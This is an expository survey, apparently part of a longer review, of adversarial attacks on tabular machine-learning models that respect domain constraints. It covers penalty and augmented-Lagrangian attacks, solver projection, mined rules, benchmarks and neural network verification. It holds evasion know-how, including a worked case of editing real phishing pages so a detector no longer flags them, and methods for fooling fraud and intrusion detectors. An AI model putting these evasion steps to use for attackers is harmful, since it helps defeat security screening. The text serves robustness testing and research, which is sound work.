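This is also relevant to a defence from the 2021 paper, in which Simonetto and colleagues added artificial features and rules to the data. Each new feature records whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and a new rule requires that record to be correct. With this defence, MoEvA2's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on the botnet network and from 97.5% to 80.4% on the loan network. But the new rules don't exclude any real application, because the system can always compute the extra features from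 the others. The defence changes the model and makes the search harder, but a longer search might still succeed. On the loan data, MoEvA2 needed about 100 generations against the defended models to reach a success rate it had reached after 12 against the undefended one.

### Weights that adjust during the attack

C-PGD keeps the weight of each penalty fixed, even if the attack keeps breaking the rule. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) lets each rule's weight change as the attack proceeds. It uses the augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for constrained optimisation, to search for the smallest change to the input that satisfies all the rules and makes the model wrong.

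Rule j has a multiplier λ_j and a penalty weight ρ_j. If the record exceeds the rule's limit by v_j, the attack adds

λ_j · v_j + ½ · ρ_j · v_j²

to the quantity it minimises. The requirement that the model be wrong has its own multiplier and weight. After each step, the attack raises λ_j by ρ_j · v_j. At regular intervals, it also multiplies ρ_j by a fixed factor if the record still breaks the rule, up to a limit. When a record satisfies a rule with room to spare, the multiplier falls back towards zero.

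Suppose the attack on the loan model stays at (7, 11, 0.7) for two steps, and ρ for the ratio rule starts at 1 and doubles after the first step. The multiplier then rises from 0 to 0.064 after the first step and to 0.191 after the second. It keeps growing as long as the violation lasts, so a tester doesn't have to guess the weight in advance. However, the method requires differentiable rules, and "o is a whole number" doesn't fit that form directly.

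With 300 iterations each, the new attack succeeded on 45.2% of Lending Club records, MoEvA2 on 19.4% and plain PGD on none. MoEvA2's population was only 64. When Nishad and colleagues raised it to 640 and allowed both attacks 625 iterations, MoEvA2 succeeded on 69.4% of records and the new attack on 56.6%, though each MoEvA2 step took about six times as long. On the other four datasets, the larger search brought the two attacks' success rates within 1.2 percentage points of each other, but MoEvA2's steps took more than 70 times as long.

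Two of those four datasets come from water plants, where the only constraint was a linear relation that Nishad and colleagues learned from normal sensor readings. An input that satisfies this relation may still be physically impossible, so the success rates of around 90% and 28% on these datasets are weaker evidence of realistic attacks than the loan results.

The same method can look for a single change that works on many records at once. It succeeded on 75.4% of test records from medical-device traffic but on only 2.9% of loans. The instalment formula probably explains much of the difference. Adding $500 to every loan requires a different change in the instalment for each combination of interest rate and term, so one fixed change can't keep many loans valid.

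### Making the repair part of the model

An ordinary repair happens after the gradient step, so the gradient doesn't reflect it. A tester can avoid this by building the rule into the function before differentiating. In the loan model, replacing r with o/t gives

s = 5o/t + 0.1o − 0.1t − 3.5

At the original record, the derivative for o is now 0.6 instead of 0.1, which matches the full effect of closing an account.

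Some generative attacks apply the same idea to a whole neural network. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models*, a blog post about research at the University of Luxembourg, describes one such method. The researchers first add a constraint layer to a generative model. The layer corrects any output that breaks a rule, for example by setting total income to the sum of salary, bonus and other income. It is differentiable, so training can take the corrections into account. They then add an adversarial loss, which rewards records that fool the target model.

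A trained generator produces an adversarial record in one pass, while CAPGD and MoEvA2 start a new search for each record. The layer also addresses the main weakness of generative models on tables, which is that they produce many invalid rows. It guarantees only that records satisfy the rules it enforces, and a valid record may still fail to fool the target.

Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025), in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, instead propose an add-on for existing attacks that applies as much of the attack's change as the constraints permit. They report that it handles linear and non-linear rules in four domains, takes little extra time, and outperforms a specialised attack for constrained tables. They also say it guarantees examples that are both valid and evasive. A method can guarantee that examples satisfy the stated rules,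 but not that every model will misclassify them. For example, the stricter loan model from the previous section rejects all seven valid records.

### Newer models under the same attacks

CAA has become a common test of model robustness. *TabularBench* uses it to evaluate more than 200 models on five tasks from finance, healthcare and security, with seven defences adapted from computer vision. The benchmark also supplies hundreds of thousands of synthetic records for training.

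*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* applies CAA to TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two models that learn a new task from labelled examples supplied with each query. On the Lending Club data, TabPFNv2 correctly identified 59.7% of the loans in the attacked class before the attack and 9.0% afterwards. TabICL fell from 59.6% to 10.2%, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, fell from 67.9% to 10.3%. STG, the most robust model on this dataset, still identified 52.6% after the attack.

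Testing with a gradient attack alone can badly understate a model's vulnerability. On phishing pages, TabICL still had 82.9% accuracy after CAPGD, but only 20.2% after CAA, which adds MoEvA2's search. An attacker may not need access to the target model either, since adversarial loans made for VIME reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about the same as attacking them directly.

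The paper also tests a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged and replaces some of its labelled examples with adversarial ones. On the loan data, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, while an adversarially trained STG reached 81.5%. These figures count only loans in the attacked class, so a model that put every application in that class would score 100%. Judging either defence therefore also requires the number of good applications the model turns down.

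### Filtering afterwards or enforcing the rules during the attack

A tester can also run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid outputs at the end. *FraudBench* measures how much this choice matters by evaluating the same trained models in four ways:

1. The attack ignores the constraints, and every output counts.
2. The attack ignores the constraints, and a filter then removes invalid outputs.
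3. The attack repairs the record after each step.
4. The attack repairs the record after each step and changes only features that a real attacker controls.

All four use CAPGD's search with ten steps and a budget of 0.1 in standardised units, but the first two leave out its constraint handling. The repair depends on the dataset. For Lending Club loans, it recomputes the instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. For IEEE-CIS (online transactions) and Sparkov (simulated card payments), it restores categories by putting a 1 in the column with the highest value and 0 in the others.

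The table shows results for an undefended neural network, averaged over three runs. A valid success is a record that satisfies all the implemented rules and changes the model's decision. PR-AUC measures how well the model ranks the rare bad cases above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of bad cases in the data.

| Evaluation | Loans: valid successes | Loans: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: valid successes | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC | Sparkov: valid successes | Sparkov: PR-AUC |
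|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 |
| No constraints | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Filter afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 |
| Repair during attack | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 | 17.0 | 0.440 |
| Repair and mutability limits | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 | 13.0 | 0.501 |

On the loan data, filtering leaves an average of 3.7 valid successes, while an attack that follows the constraints from the start finds 2,832.3. The model was already weak before the attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.308. It appears almost unaffected in the filtered evaluation, which gives 0.306. The other three evaluations give 0.105, which is worse than the score of about 0.20 expected from a random ranking, since 20% of the loans are bad.

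On the loan data, limiting the attacker to fewer features raised the number of valid successes. With repair alone, 73% of the changed decisions came from valid records, which implies a total of about 2,830 changed decisions. With the mutability limits, the total was almost the same, but every record was valid. The repair fixes violations of only some rules, so an attack that can alter the number of open accounts can still break "open accounts do not exceed total accounts". A borrower can't edit credit-bureau records, so the limits probably prevented such violations while leaving the attack the features it needed.

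On IEEE-CIS, the mutability limits had the opposite effect and cut the valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. *FraudBench* explains that the model relies heavily on features that the platform controls, so an attacker who can change only the transaction details has little influence. The category repair did not give the attack new options here either. With a budget of 0.1, the original category's column can fall only from 1 to 0.9 and the others can rise only to 0.1, so the repair always restores the original category. The 93.7 valid successes must therefore have come from changes to numerical features.

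On IEEE-CIS, a realistic attack lowers PR-AUC only from 0.433 to 0.412, so the reassuring filtered score gives roughly the right impression. The filtered score on the loan data looks equally reassuring but is badly misleading. Filtering measures how often an attack that ignores the rules happens to produce a valid record, which depends on the attack and the rules as well as the model. No attacked IEEE-CIS record survived the filter, yet the filtered score is exactly the score without any attack. The benchmark apparently replaced the discarded records with the originals, in which case the filtered score doesn't measure robustness at all.

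A fourth dataset served as a control. Its features are anonymised, so *FraudBench* could not state any rules for them, and filtering made no difference.

Filtering can also change which model looks best. FraudBench compared three kinds of model using Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last when every output counted, and filtering swapped them. On the loan data, filtering moved an ensemble ahead of XGBoost, but only by 0.367 to 0.360. FraudBench did not run Square Attack with the constraints built in, so neither ranking shows which model would best resist a realistic attacker.

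*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* found a similar effect with a scoring system that heavily discounts invalid and distant outputs instead of removing them. On a robustness scale from 0 to 100, a network-intrusion detector scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case against unconstrained attacks. Against attacks suited to tabular data, it scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case. The discount made the detector look safer against the unconstrained attacks, which were less suited to testing it. The constraints don't account for the whole difference, though, because only the second group included A2PM, a strong attack.

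The choice of evaluation also affects conclusions about defences. Under repair and mutability limits, adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC on the loan data from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's score without an attack. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were smaller. Clipping extreme values before prediction did not help on any of the three datasets. If the benchmark had used only the filter, the undefended loan model would have scored 0.306, and adversarial training would have seemed to help very little.

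The budget in these comparisons is less strict than it appears. *FraudBench* clips each record to the budget and then repairs it, but its published procedure doesn't then check the distance again. A recomputed instalment could therefore end up more than 0.1 from its original value, as r did in the loan example. The gap between 3.7 and 2,832.3 is probably too large for this to explain, but some of the 2,832.3 may lie outside the stated budget.

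## Using a solver to correct an attacked input

The repair step in attacks such as CAPGD recomputes one feature from the others, which works for a rule like r = o/t. Many rules don't determine a single value, though. For example, "open accounts do not exceed total accounts" excludes some records but leaves many possible corrections. Several rules may also restrict the same feature. A constraint solver can search for values that satisfy all these rules together.

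In the combined method, a gradient attack first looks for a record that fools the model. The tester then fixes most of that record's features at their attacked values, leaves a few free, and uses a solver to look for values of the free features that satisfy the domain constraints. This step, called solver projection, has little in common with the projection in PGD, which only clips a record to the budget.

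### Which features to free

In the loan example, PGD's full step ended at the impossible record (7, 11, 0.7). The solver's answer depends on which features the tester frees. Here the formula contains the domain constraints and the budget:

| Free features | Possible answers | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| t | (7, 10, 0.7) | approve |
| r | none, because 7/11 = 0.636 is outside the budget | – |
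| o | none, because it would take 7.7 open accounts | – |
| o and t | (7, 10, 0.7) | approve |
| o and r | (8, 11, 0.727) or (9, 11, 0.818) | approve or reject |
| t and r | (7, 10, 0.7) or (7, 9, 0.778) | approve or reject |
| o, t and r | any of the seven valid records | approve for two, reject for five |

The solver may return "unsat" if the tester frees too few features, but freeing too many may let the correction undo the attack. With all three features free, the solver could return (8, 10, 0.8), the record the attack started from. The formula doesn't include the model, so the tester has to run the model on every corrected record.

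Some solvers can also minimise a quantity, so a tester could ask for the valid record closest to the attacked one, (7, 11, 0.7). Measured in units of each feature's budget, (7, 10, 0.7) is 1 away and (8, 11, 0.727) is about 1.27 away, so the solver would return (7, 10, 0.7) even if every feature were free to change. That works here, but a valid record close to a misclassified one may still be classified correctly.

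To choose which features to free, Sheatsley and colleagues counted how many rules each feature's value in the attacked record satisfied by itself. They freed the 20% of features with the lowest counts, which is two features in each of their datasets, and kept the others fixed. Fixing a value that satisfies many rules ensures that those rules hold whatever values the solver gives the free features. Their solver used DPLL, a standard search procedure for logical formulas, which assigns a value to one variable, works out what that forces elsewhere, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Because DPLL works by extending a partial assignment, it can start from a record in which some features are already fixed.

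CaFA, the attack system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, uses the same ranking but replaces the fixed 20% with a search for the smallest number of free features that lets the SMT solver Z3 find a solution, up to half of the features. Freeing one more feature can't make a solvable problem unsolvable, because the solver could leave that feature as it was, so a binary search is enough.

The search frees features in ranked order, though, so it may miss a smaller set that works. If r ranked first in the loan example and t second, freeing r alone would fail, and the search would free both. The solver might then return (7, 9, 0.778), which the model rejects, although freeing t alone would have produced an adversarial record.

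### Learning rules by deleting the false ones

Many tabular datasets have no written domain constraints, so Sheatsley and colleagues learned the constraints with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with every possible clause, which is a list of conditions joined by "or", with one condition per feature. It then deletes each clause that a genuine record breaks.

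Suppose a tester applies this to the seven valid loan records and sorts the ratios into two bins, up to 0.8 and above 0.8. Each clause then has the form "o is this, or t is that, or r is in this bin". With three values for o, three for t and two bins, there are 18 possible clauses. The original record, (8, 10, 0.8), deletes "o = 7, or t = 9, or r is above 0.8", because none of the three conditions holds for it. After all seven records, one clause remains:

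o = 9, or t = 9, or r is at most 0.8

This clause correctly rejects (7, 11, 0.9) but accepts (7, 11, 0.7), so a tester who relied on it would count PGD's impossible record as valid.

Clauses can be stricter if each condition may list several values. Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with two features, one with values A to D and the other with values 1 to 4. The genuine records are (A, 4), (B, 4), (C, 4) and (D, 1). With one value per condition, the only surviving clause is "the first feature is D or the second is 4", which accepts 7 of the 16 possible records. With two values per condition, the surviving clauses accept 5 records. With three, they accept only the 4 genuine records, so the algorithm has merely memorised the data.

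Sheatsley and colleagues used one value per condition to give the attacker as much freedom as the method allows. This looser form also takes much less computation. Even so, the number of possible clauses is the product of the number of values each feature can take, which is about 10,000 for their traffic data and 8,400 for their web pages. Roughly half of the traffic clauses and a quarter of the web page clauses survived. Checking the clauses took 180 seconds for the traffic data and 7 seconds for the web pages, but the whole process took more than three days for the traffic data and about one day for the web pages, nearly all of it spent sorting continuous features into bins.

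Some of the learned rules match what experts know about networks, such as the rule that a connection the other side rejects at the start carries no data. Others reflect patterns in the dataset that may not hold elsewhere. In one, connections to a particular service that fail during set-up are spread over many destinations. Ordinary traffic could break this rule, which holds in the dataset because almost all of those connections came from attackers probing the network.

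### Learning which values cannot occur together

Valiant's algorithm deletes a rule after a single violation, so one mistyped record can remove a true rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead used denial constraints, which come from database research and list conditions that may not all hold at once. They allowed each constraint a violation rate of up to 1%.

*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of two kinds of constraint. One kind applies to a single record, such as "nobody is under 17 and has a doctorate". The other compares two records. For example, among New York homes of the same type, no home has more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another but less floor space.

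A similar comparison works for the loans. If two applicants each have at least one open account, and the first has more accounts in total but no more open accounts than the second, the first must have a lower ratio. PGD's record (7, 11, 0.7) breaks this rule when compared with (7, 10, 0.7), but not when compared with the original, (8, 10, 0.8). The tester can therefore use the rule to detect the impossible record only if the data contain a suitable applicant for comparison.

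Checking every constraint against every training record would create an enormous formula, so Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the constraints, favouring those that were short, well supported by the data and seldom violated. For most experiments, they kept 5,000 constraints and one comparison record for each. They also limited each condition to comparing a feature with the same feature in another record. Such conditions can't express addition or division, so they can only approximate formulas such as r = o/t or the one for a loan instalment, using many comparisons.

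### Soundness and completeness

A rule set is sound if it accepts only genuine records, and complete if it accepts all genuine records. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a set with no rules is complete and a set that rejects every record is sound. Adding a rule never makes a set less sound or more complete.

A model looks too weak when unsound rules lead the tester to count impossible records as successful attacks, and too strong when incomplete rules lead the tester to throw away attacks that could really happen.

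Ben-Tov and colleagues estimated both properties on 1,500 records from a bank's marketing campaign that were not used to learn the rules. Completeness was the share of these records that satisfied the learned rules. To estimate soundness, they took records that satisfied the learned rules, altered each one to break a reference rule, and counted how many of the altered records the learned rules rejected. The four reference rules came from earlier work. One requires the outcome of the previous campaign to be "unknown" for any client the bank had not contacted before.

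| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's rules let through more than nine in ten of the altered records, and 100 denial constraints did about as well as all 51,000. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000 because it best balanced the two scores, as measured by their harmonic mean, although it also rejects about 12% of genuine clients.

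The soundness scores depend on the accuracy of the reference rules, one of which requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old. This holds for 99.8% of the bank's records, but a married 40-year-old student is possible. The scores therefore partly measure how well the learned rules reproduce patterns in this table.

### Two conclusions about robustness

With two features free, the solver could not correct about 40% of the records that PGD produced from the phishing data. Projecting PGD's outputs restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, with the uncorrectable records counted as correctly classified. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that domain constraints make models more robust.

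In the traffic experiments, running PGD for many steps produced more records that the solver couldn't correct, and the model's measured accuracy went up. Accuracy rose because the attack had moved those records too far for the solver to correct by changing two features, not because the model had become more robust.

The solver corrected nearly all the invalid outputs of the Constrained Saliency Projection, an attack from the same study that changes one feature at a time. So the solver's failure rate depended heavily on how many features the attack had changed, as well as on the rules.

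Sheatsley and colleagues also tried enforcing the rules at every step instead of once at the end. They found that the valid records around an input sometimes formed small isolated groups that the attack couldn't leave. The loan example is an extreme case because r = o/t, so changing any single feature makes the record invalid. An attack that changed one feature at a time and had to stay valid would never leave (8, 10, 0.8). Projecting at the end lets the attack pass through invalid records on the way to a valid one.

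Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their attack, CaFA, on the same phishing data with the same kind of rules and reached a feasible success rate of 87.6%, compared with at most 60% for the 2021 attacks. Part of CaFA's advantage comes from TabPGD, a version of PGD that it runs before the solver. TabPGD makes its step for each numerical feature proportional to that feature's range, so it can lengthen a web address by a character or two while changing a percentage by a small fraction. It also rounds whole-number features, switches categorical features directly from one category to another, and stops as soon as the model makes a mistake.

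CaFA then uses a procedure called CWL0 to reduce the number of changed features. The procedure estimates how much each feature's change contributed to the attack, freezes the least important feature at its original value, and runs TabPGD again. It repeats these steps until the attack no longer succeeds, up to a limit of 30 rounds.

In the loan example, r accounts for most of the fall in s, so the procedure would freeze the two counts and change only r, ending at (8, 10, 0.7), where s is −0.2. Freeing o then gives the adversarial record (7, 10, 0.7), but freeing r gives back the original, and freeing t gives no valid record because 8/0.7 is not a whole number. Changing fewer features leaves less to correct, but it doesn't determine which feature the solver should adjust.

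Ben-Tov and colleagues ran three attacks with and without the solver on the phishing data, the bank data and Adult, a set of census records used to predict income. The table gives the feasible success rate under Valiant's rules:

| Attack | Phishing: no solver | Phishing: with solver | Bank: no solver | Bank: with solver | Adult: no solver | Adult: with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.3% | 67.1% | 54.3% | 26.9% | 24.5% | 51.2% |
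| TabPGD | 54.7% | 82.5% | 66.9% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 82.7% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 77.7% | 87.6% | 68.2% | 87.8% | 79.9% | 83.2% |

On the phishing data, suitable steps raised the rate from 3.3% to 54.7% before any correction, and freezing features added 23 percentage points. The solver helped most when the attack performed worst. Freezing features hardly changed the results on the other two datasets, so step sizes and the handling of feature types seem to matter more in general.

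PGD's drop on the bank data is odd, because the solver couldn't have lowered the rate if it had left valid records unchanged. The two PGD runs may have used different settings, or the solver may also have corrected records whose changes exceeded the size limit.

The gap between 60% and 87.6% doesn't isolate the effect of the better method either. The 2021 code was not public, and when Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt that version of PGD, it reached only 32.4%. They also trained a much larger network and binned continuous features differently, so the rules were of the same kind but not identical. Comparisons within their own experiments are more reliable, and they show that an attack designed for tables succeeds far more often. Valiant's rules alone therefore gave the phishing model little protection.

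### What happens under stricter rules

Passing Valiant's rules is a low bar, given how many impossible bank records they accept. When CaFA had to satisfy the 5,000 denial constraints instead, its success rate fell sharply. The table compares the attacks on ordinary neural networks:

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
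| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| TabPGD with solver | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 and solver | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

CaFA still did better than the penalty-based attacks, but on the bank data its rate was less than a third of the 88% it reached under Valiant's rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues also varied the number of denial constraints on that dataset. About 78% of attacks succeeded with a small set that balanced soundness and completeness poorly, compared with about 30% with a set close to the best balance.

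The conclusion that constraints add robustness therefore holds only in a weaker form: strict rules leave an attacker with fewer options, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the fall in attack success comes from rejecting impossible records that the looser rules allowed. But the stricter rules also reject some genuine clients, and probably some attacks that a real client could carry out.

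In the phishing results, the correction also undid many of the attacks. After TabPGD with CWL0, the model misclassified 94.0% of the records, but only 49.6% satisfied the rules. Projection raised the valid share to 93.3% and cut the misclassified share to 63.5%. The share that was both valid and misclassified rose only from 47.4% to 58.5%. A few records remained invalid because the solver found no solution even with half the features free.

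Freezing features lowered CaFA's success slightly in this test, but the successful phishing records differed from the originals in fewer features, about 3.1 of the ten on average compared with 5.5 without freezing. Freezing also shortened the solver's work, which was the main bottleneck in CaFA's running time.

On TabNet, a different neural-network architecture, CaFA beat MoEvA2 on all three datasets when it used the solver with the denial constraints, but MoEvA2 did better on two of them when CaFA did not.

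### Real phishing pages

A record that satisfies the learned rules may still not describe anything real. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on 11 phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive. They computed each page's feature vector, ran CaFA on it, and then tried to edit the page and its address by hand to match CaFA's output.

For one page, CaFA lengthened the address from 112 to 113 characters, reduced its digits from 15 to 14, and turned on the feature for the "mailto" function. The researchers put the function in JavaScript that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, but the detector no longer recognised it.

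They managed this for up to about 55% of the pages (6 of 11). The mined rules did not improve on TabPGD with CWL0 alone. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, the rules captured coarse relations, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters. They missed subtler ones between the percentages of different kinds of link, such as the limit that rules out "100% empty links and 20% external links". The solver could therefore break a real constraint when it adjusted a vector to satisfy the mined rules.

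Eleven pages and one detector are too few to rank the methods precisely, but the result shows why a success rate measured against mined rules can't replace a test on real objects. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use CaFA to attack models trained on the same three datasets and describe it as ensuring valid inputs. Given the phishing result, it does so only to the extent that the mined rules describe real inputs accurately.

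### How hard the correction is

Asael and colleagues studied projection for counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change to the input would have led to a different decision. A rejected applicant might learn, for example, that a lower ratio of open accounts would have led to approval. As in adversarial testing, the goal is to find a nearby valid record that the model classifies differently, but the new classification doesn't have to be a mistake.

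Deciding whether any record satisfies a set of denial constraints is NP-hard, even if each constraint concerns only one record. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. The proof translates a logical formula into a table with one yes-or-no feature per variable. A clause such as "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are false and c is true, so a denial constraint forbids that combination. A record that obeys all the constraints is a solution to the formula, and deciding whether a formula has a solution is a standard NP-hard problem.

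In an adversarial test, the original record already satisfies the rules, so at least one valid record exists. If the tester holds some features at their attacked values, the original may no longer fit, and finding a valid record can be difficult. But holding most features constant keeps the search small. For example, two free features with ten possible values each give only 100 combinations to check.

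The number of comparisons between records was the larger practical problem. One of the datasets, taken from the US census, had 94,786 records and 200 constraints, which became about 7.2 million conditions for Z3. When the program rebuilt the solver's formula for every projection, producing explanations took 18,871 seconds, more than five hours. Asael and colleagues reduced this in two ways:

- Building the formula once and reusing it cut the time to 301 seconds, after 6,168 seconds of preparation.
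- Leaving out irrelevant comparisons cut the number of conditions by 96.5% and the time to 334 seconds, with no preparation.

The second method skips comparisons that fixed features make unnecessary. If a constraint applies only to homes of the same type and the type can't change, there is no need to compare a condo with a house. An attack that holds most features at their attacked values could skip comparisons in the same way. On the smaller Adult dataset, with about 30,000 records, a prepared solver took 0.35 seconds per projection.

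A simpler alternative to the solver is to return the closest genuine record in the dataset, which is certain to be realistic. When some features had to stay fixed, this method found no suitable record in 10% to 20% of cases. When it did find one, the record was 63% to 197% further from the original than the solver's answer on three of the four datasets. An adversarial test limits how far an input can be from the original, so many of those records would be too far away to count.

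None of the records that Asael and colleagues produced violated a constraint, whereas 55.9% to 100% of those from DiCE, a standard tool for counterfactuals, violated at least one. For the census data, however, they mined 2,566 constraints and kept a random sample of 200 to limit computation, so a record that satisfies those 200 may violate some of the others.

Correcting an attacked input can also undo the change in the model's prediction. In one example, a model predicts that a Manhattan condo of 679 square feet, with one bedroom and one bathroom, costs less than a million dollars. Enlarging it to 1,750 square feet changes the prediction. But the data contain a 704-square-foot condo with more bedrooms and bathrooms, so the rules don't allow the one-bedroom condo to be larger than that. The solver reduces its size to 704 square feet, and the prediction changes back.

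After such a failure, their program changes the corrected record again, projects the result, and repeats until it has enough valid records with the new prediction. To stop the solver from returning nearly the same record each time, they require each new answer to differ clearly from earlier ones in at least two features.

A tester could do something similar with the loans by forbidding each record the solver has already returned. Only five of the seven valid records are correctly rejected, so the solver would return an adversarial record by its sixth answer. But with 47 features, it could return valid but correctly classified records for a very long time.

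## Solving for the adversarial input with the model in the formula

Solver projection leaves the model out of the formula, so the solver may return a valid record that the model classifies correctly. If the tester writes the model as constraints too, one search can look for a record that is valid, within the budget and misclassified. For the loan example, the record has to satisfy three groups of conditions:

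- validity: o and t are integers, t ≥ 1, 0 ≤ o ≤ t, r · t = o
- budget: 7 ≤ o ≤ 9, 9 ≤ t ≤ 11, 0.7 ≤ r ≤ 0.9
- misclassification: 5r + 0.1o − 0.1t − 3.5 ≤ 0

Exactly two records satisfy the formula, (7, 10, 0.7) and (8, 11, 0.727), and a solver may return either. If the tester excludes both and runs the solver again, it returns "unsat". The tester doesn't have to decide which features to free or run the model on each candidate. Without the rule r · t = o, the solver could return PGD's impossible record, (7, 11, 0.7).

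Researchers usually call this kind of search neural network verification because they often hope for "unsat", meaning that no input within the budget fools the model. The tools, called verifiers, search for adversarial inputs as much as for proofs.

### Writing a ReLU as constraints

The loan model is a single linear formula, which a solver can use directly. A neural network alternates linear formulas with simple non-linear functions, most often the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. The linear parts become equations directly, because a trained network's weights are fixed numbers. Each ReLU needs a case split on whether z is positive. *Incorrect by Construction* (Papusha, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the translation for Z3.

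To see it on the loans, put a ReLU after the score, so that a = max(0, s), and let the model reject when a is above 0. Its decisions stay the same. The ReLU becomes

(s > 0 ⇒ a = s) ∧ (s ≤ 0 ⇒ a = 0)

where ⇒ means "implies". When s is above 0 the unit is active, and otherwise it is inactive. Misclassification is now the condition a = 0. For a network that picks the class with the highest output, misclassification is a set of inequalities. To make a digit classifier answer "7", the output for 7 has to exceed each of the other nine.

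A mixed-integer solver does the same job with linear inequalities, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. It needs limits on s. Within the budget, s is lowest at −0.4 and highest at 1. With a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, the ReLU becomes four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ s, a ≤ δ, a ≤ s + 0.4(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force a = s. If δ is 0, the first and third force a = 0. In general, when z lies between l and u, the last two inequalities are a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ). A unit whose input can't change sign within the budget is stable, meaning always active or always inactive, so it needs no δ. Tight limits show that more units are stable, so more δs can be removed before the search begins.

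The formula grows only in proportion to the network, but the arithmetic can still be slow. Papusha and colleagues found that exact calculation with the network's many-digit weights often took most of the solver's time. They rounded the model's own weights, so the formula still described a real network, though a less accurate one.

### Decision trees

A gradient attack fails on a decision tree because the tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. Trees are convenient for a solver, however, and in 2016 Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph published a mixed-integer encoding of tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees.

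Suppose a lender uses two trees and rejects an application when their outputs add up to more than 0:

- Tree 1 gives −0.4 if r ≤ 0.75. Otherwise it gives 0.3 if t ≤ 10 and 0.1 if t > 10.
- Tree 2 gives −0.2 if o ≤ 7 and 0.2 if o > 7.

These trees make the same decisions as the original model on all seven valid records. The encoding has one yes-or-no variable for each test, such as p for "r ≤ 0.75" and q for "t ≤ 10", and one variable for each leaf, the end point that holds an output. In tree 1, with leaves A, B and C in the order above,

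A + B + C = 1, A ≤ p, B ≤ 1 − p, B ≤ q, C ≤ 1 − p, C ≤ 1 − q

so the solver can select a leaf only if the tests on the way to it come out right. The tree's output is −0.4A + 0.3B + 0.1C, which is linear. Further inequalities tie p and q to the values of r and t, and keep tests on the same feature consistent: a ratio below 0.75 is also below 0.8. The solver then looks for a record whose selected leaves sum to 0 or less.

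### Adding the domain rules

Linear domain rules, such as o ≤ t, can be added directly to the formula. If u is 1 for UDP traffic and g is 1 when a TCP flag is set, the rule "UDP traffic has no TCP flags" becomes g ≤ 1 − u. Mutability rules are just as easy to add because the original values are known numbers.

Products and ratios are harder to solve for because they require multiplying two unknowns, as in r · t = o, so the formula is no longer linear. Papusha and colleagues had the same problem when they used a solver to change a network instead of its input. They adjusted only the biases, the constants that a network adds in each layer, because an unknown weight would have multiplied other unknowns.

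Sometimes splitting a non-linear rule into cases makes it linear. In the loan example t can only be 9, 10 or 11, so the ratio rule becomes "9r = o, 10r = o or 11r = o, depending on t". If t could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, the rule would need 1,000 cases. A rule can also become linear when the attacker can't change some of its features. The formula for a loan instalment involves powers and a division, but if the interest rate is fixed at 1% a month and the term at 36 months, it reduces to I = 0.033214 · L. If the interest rate can vary, the tester needs an approximation or a solver for non-linear arithmetic, which is usually slower.

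### From Reluplex to branch and bound

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids trying most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing on that unit.

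Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that the original queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Faster hardware accounts for part of that gain.

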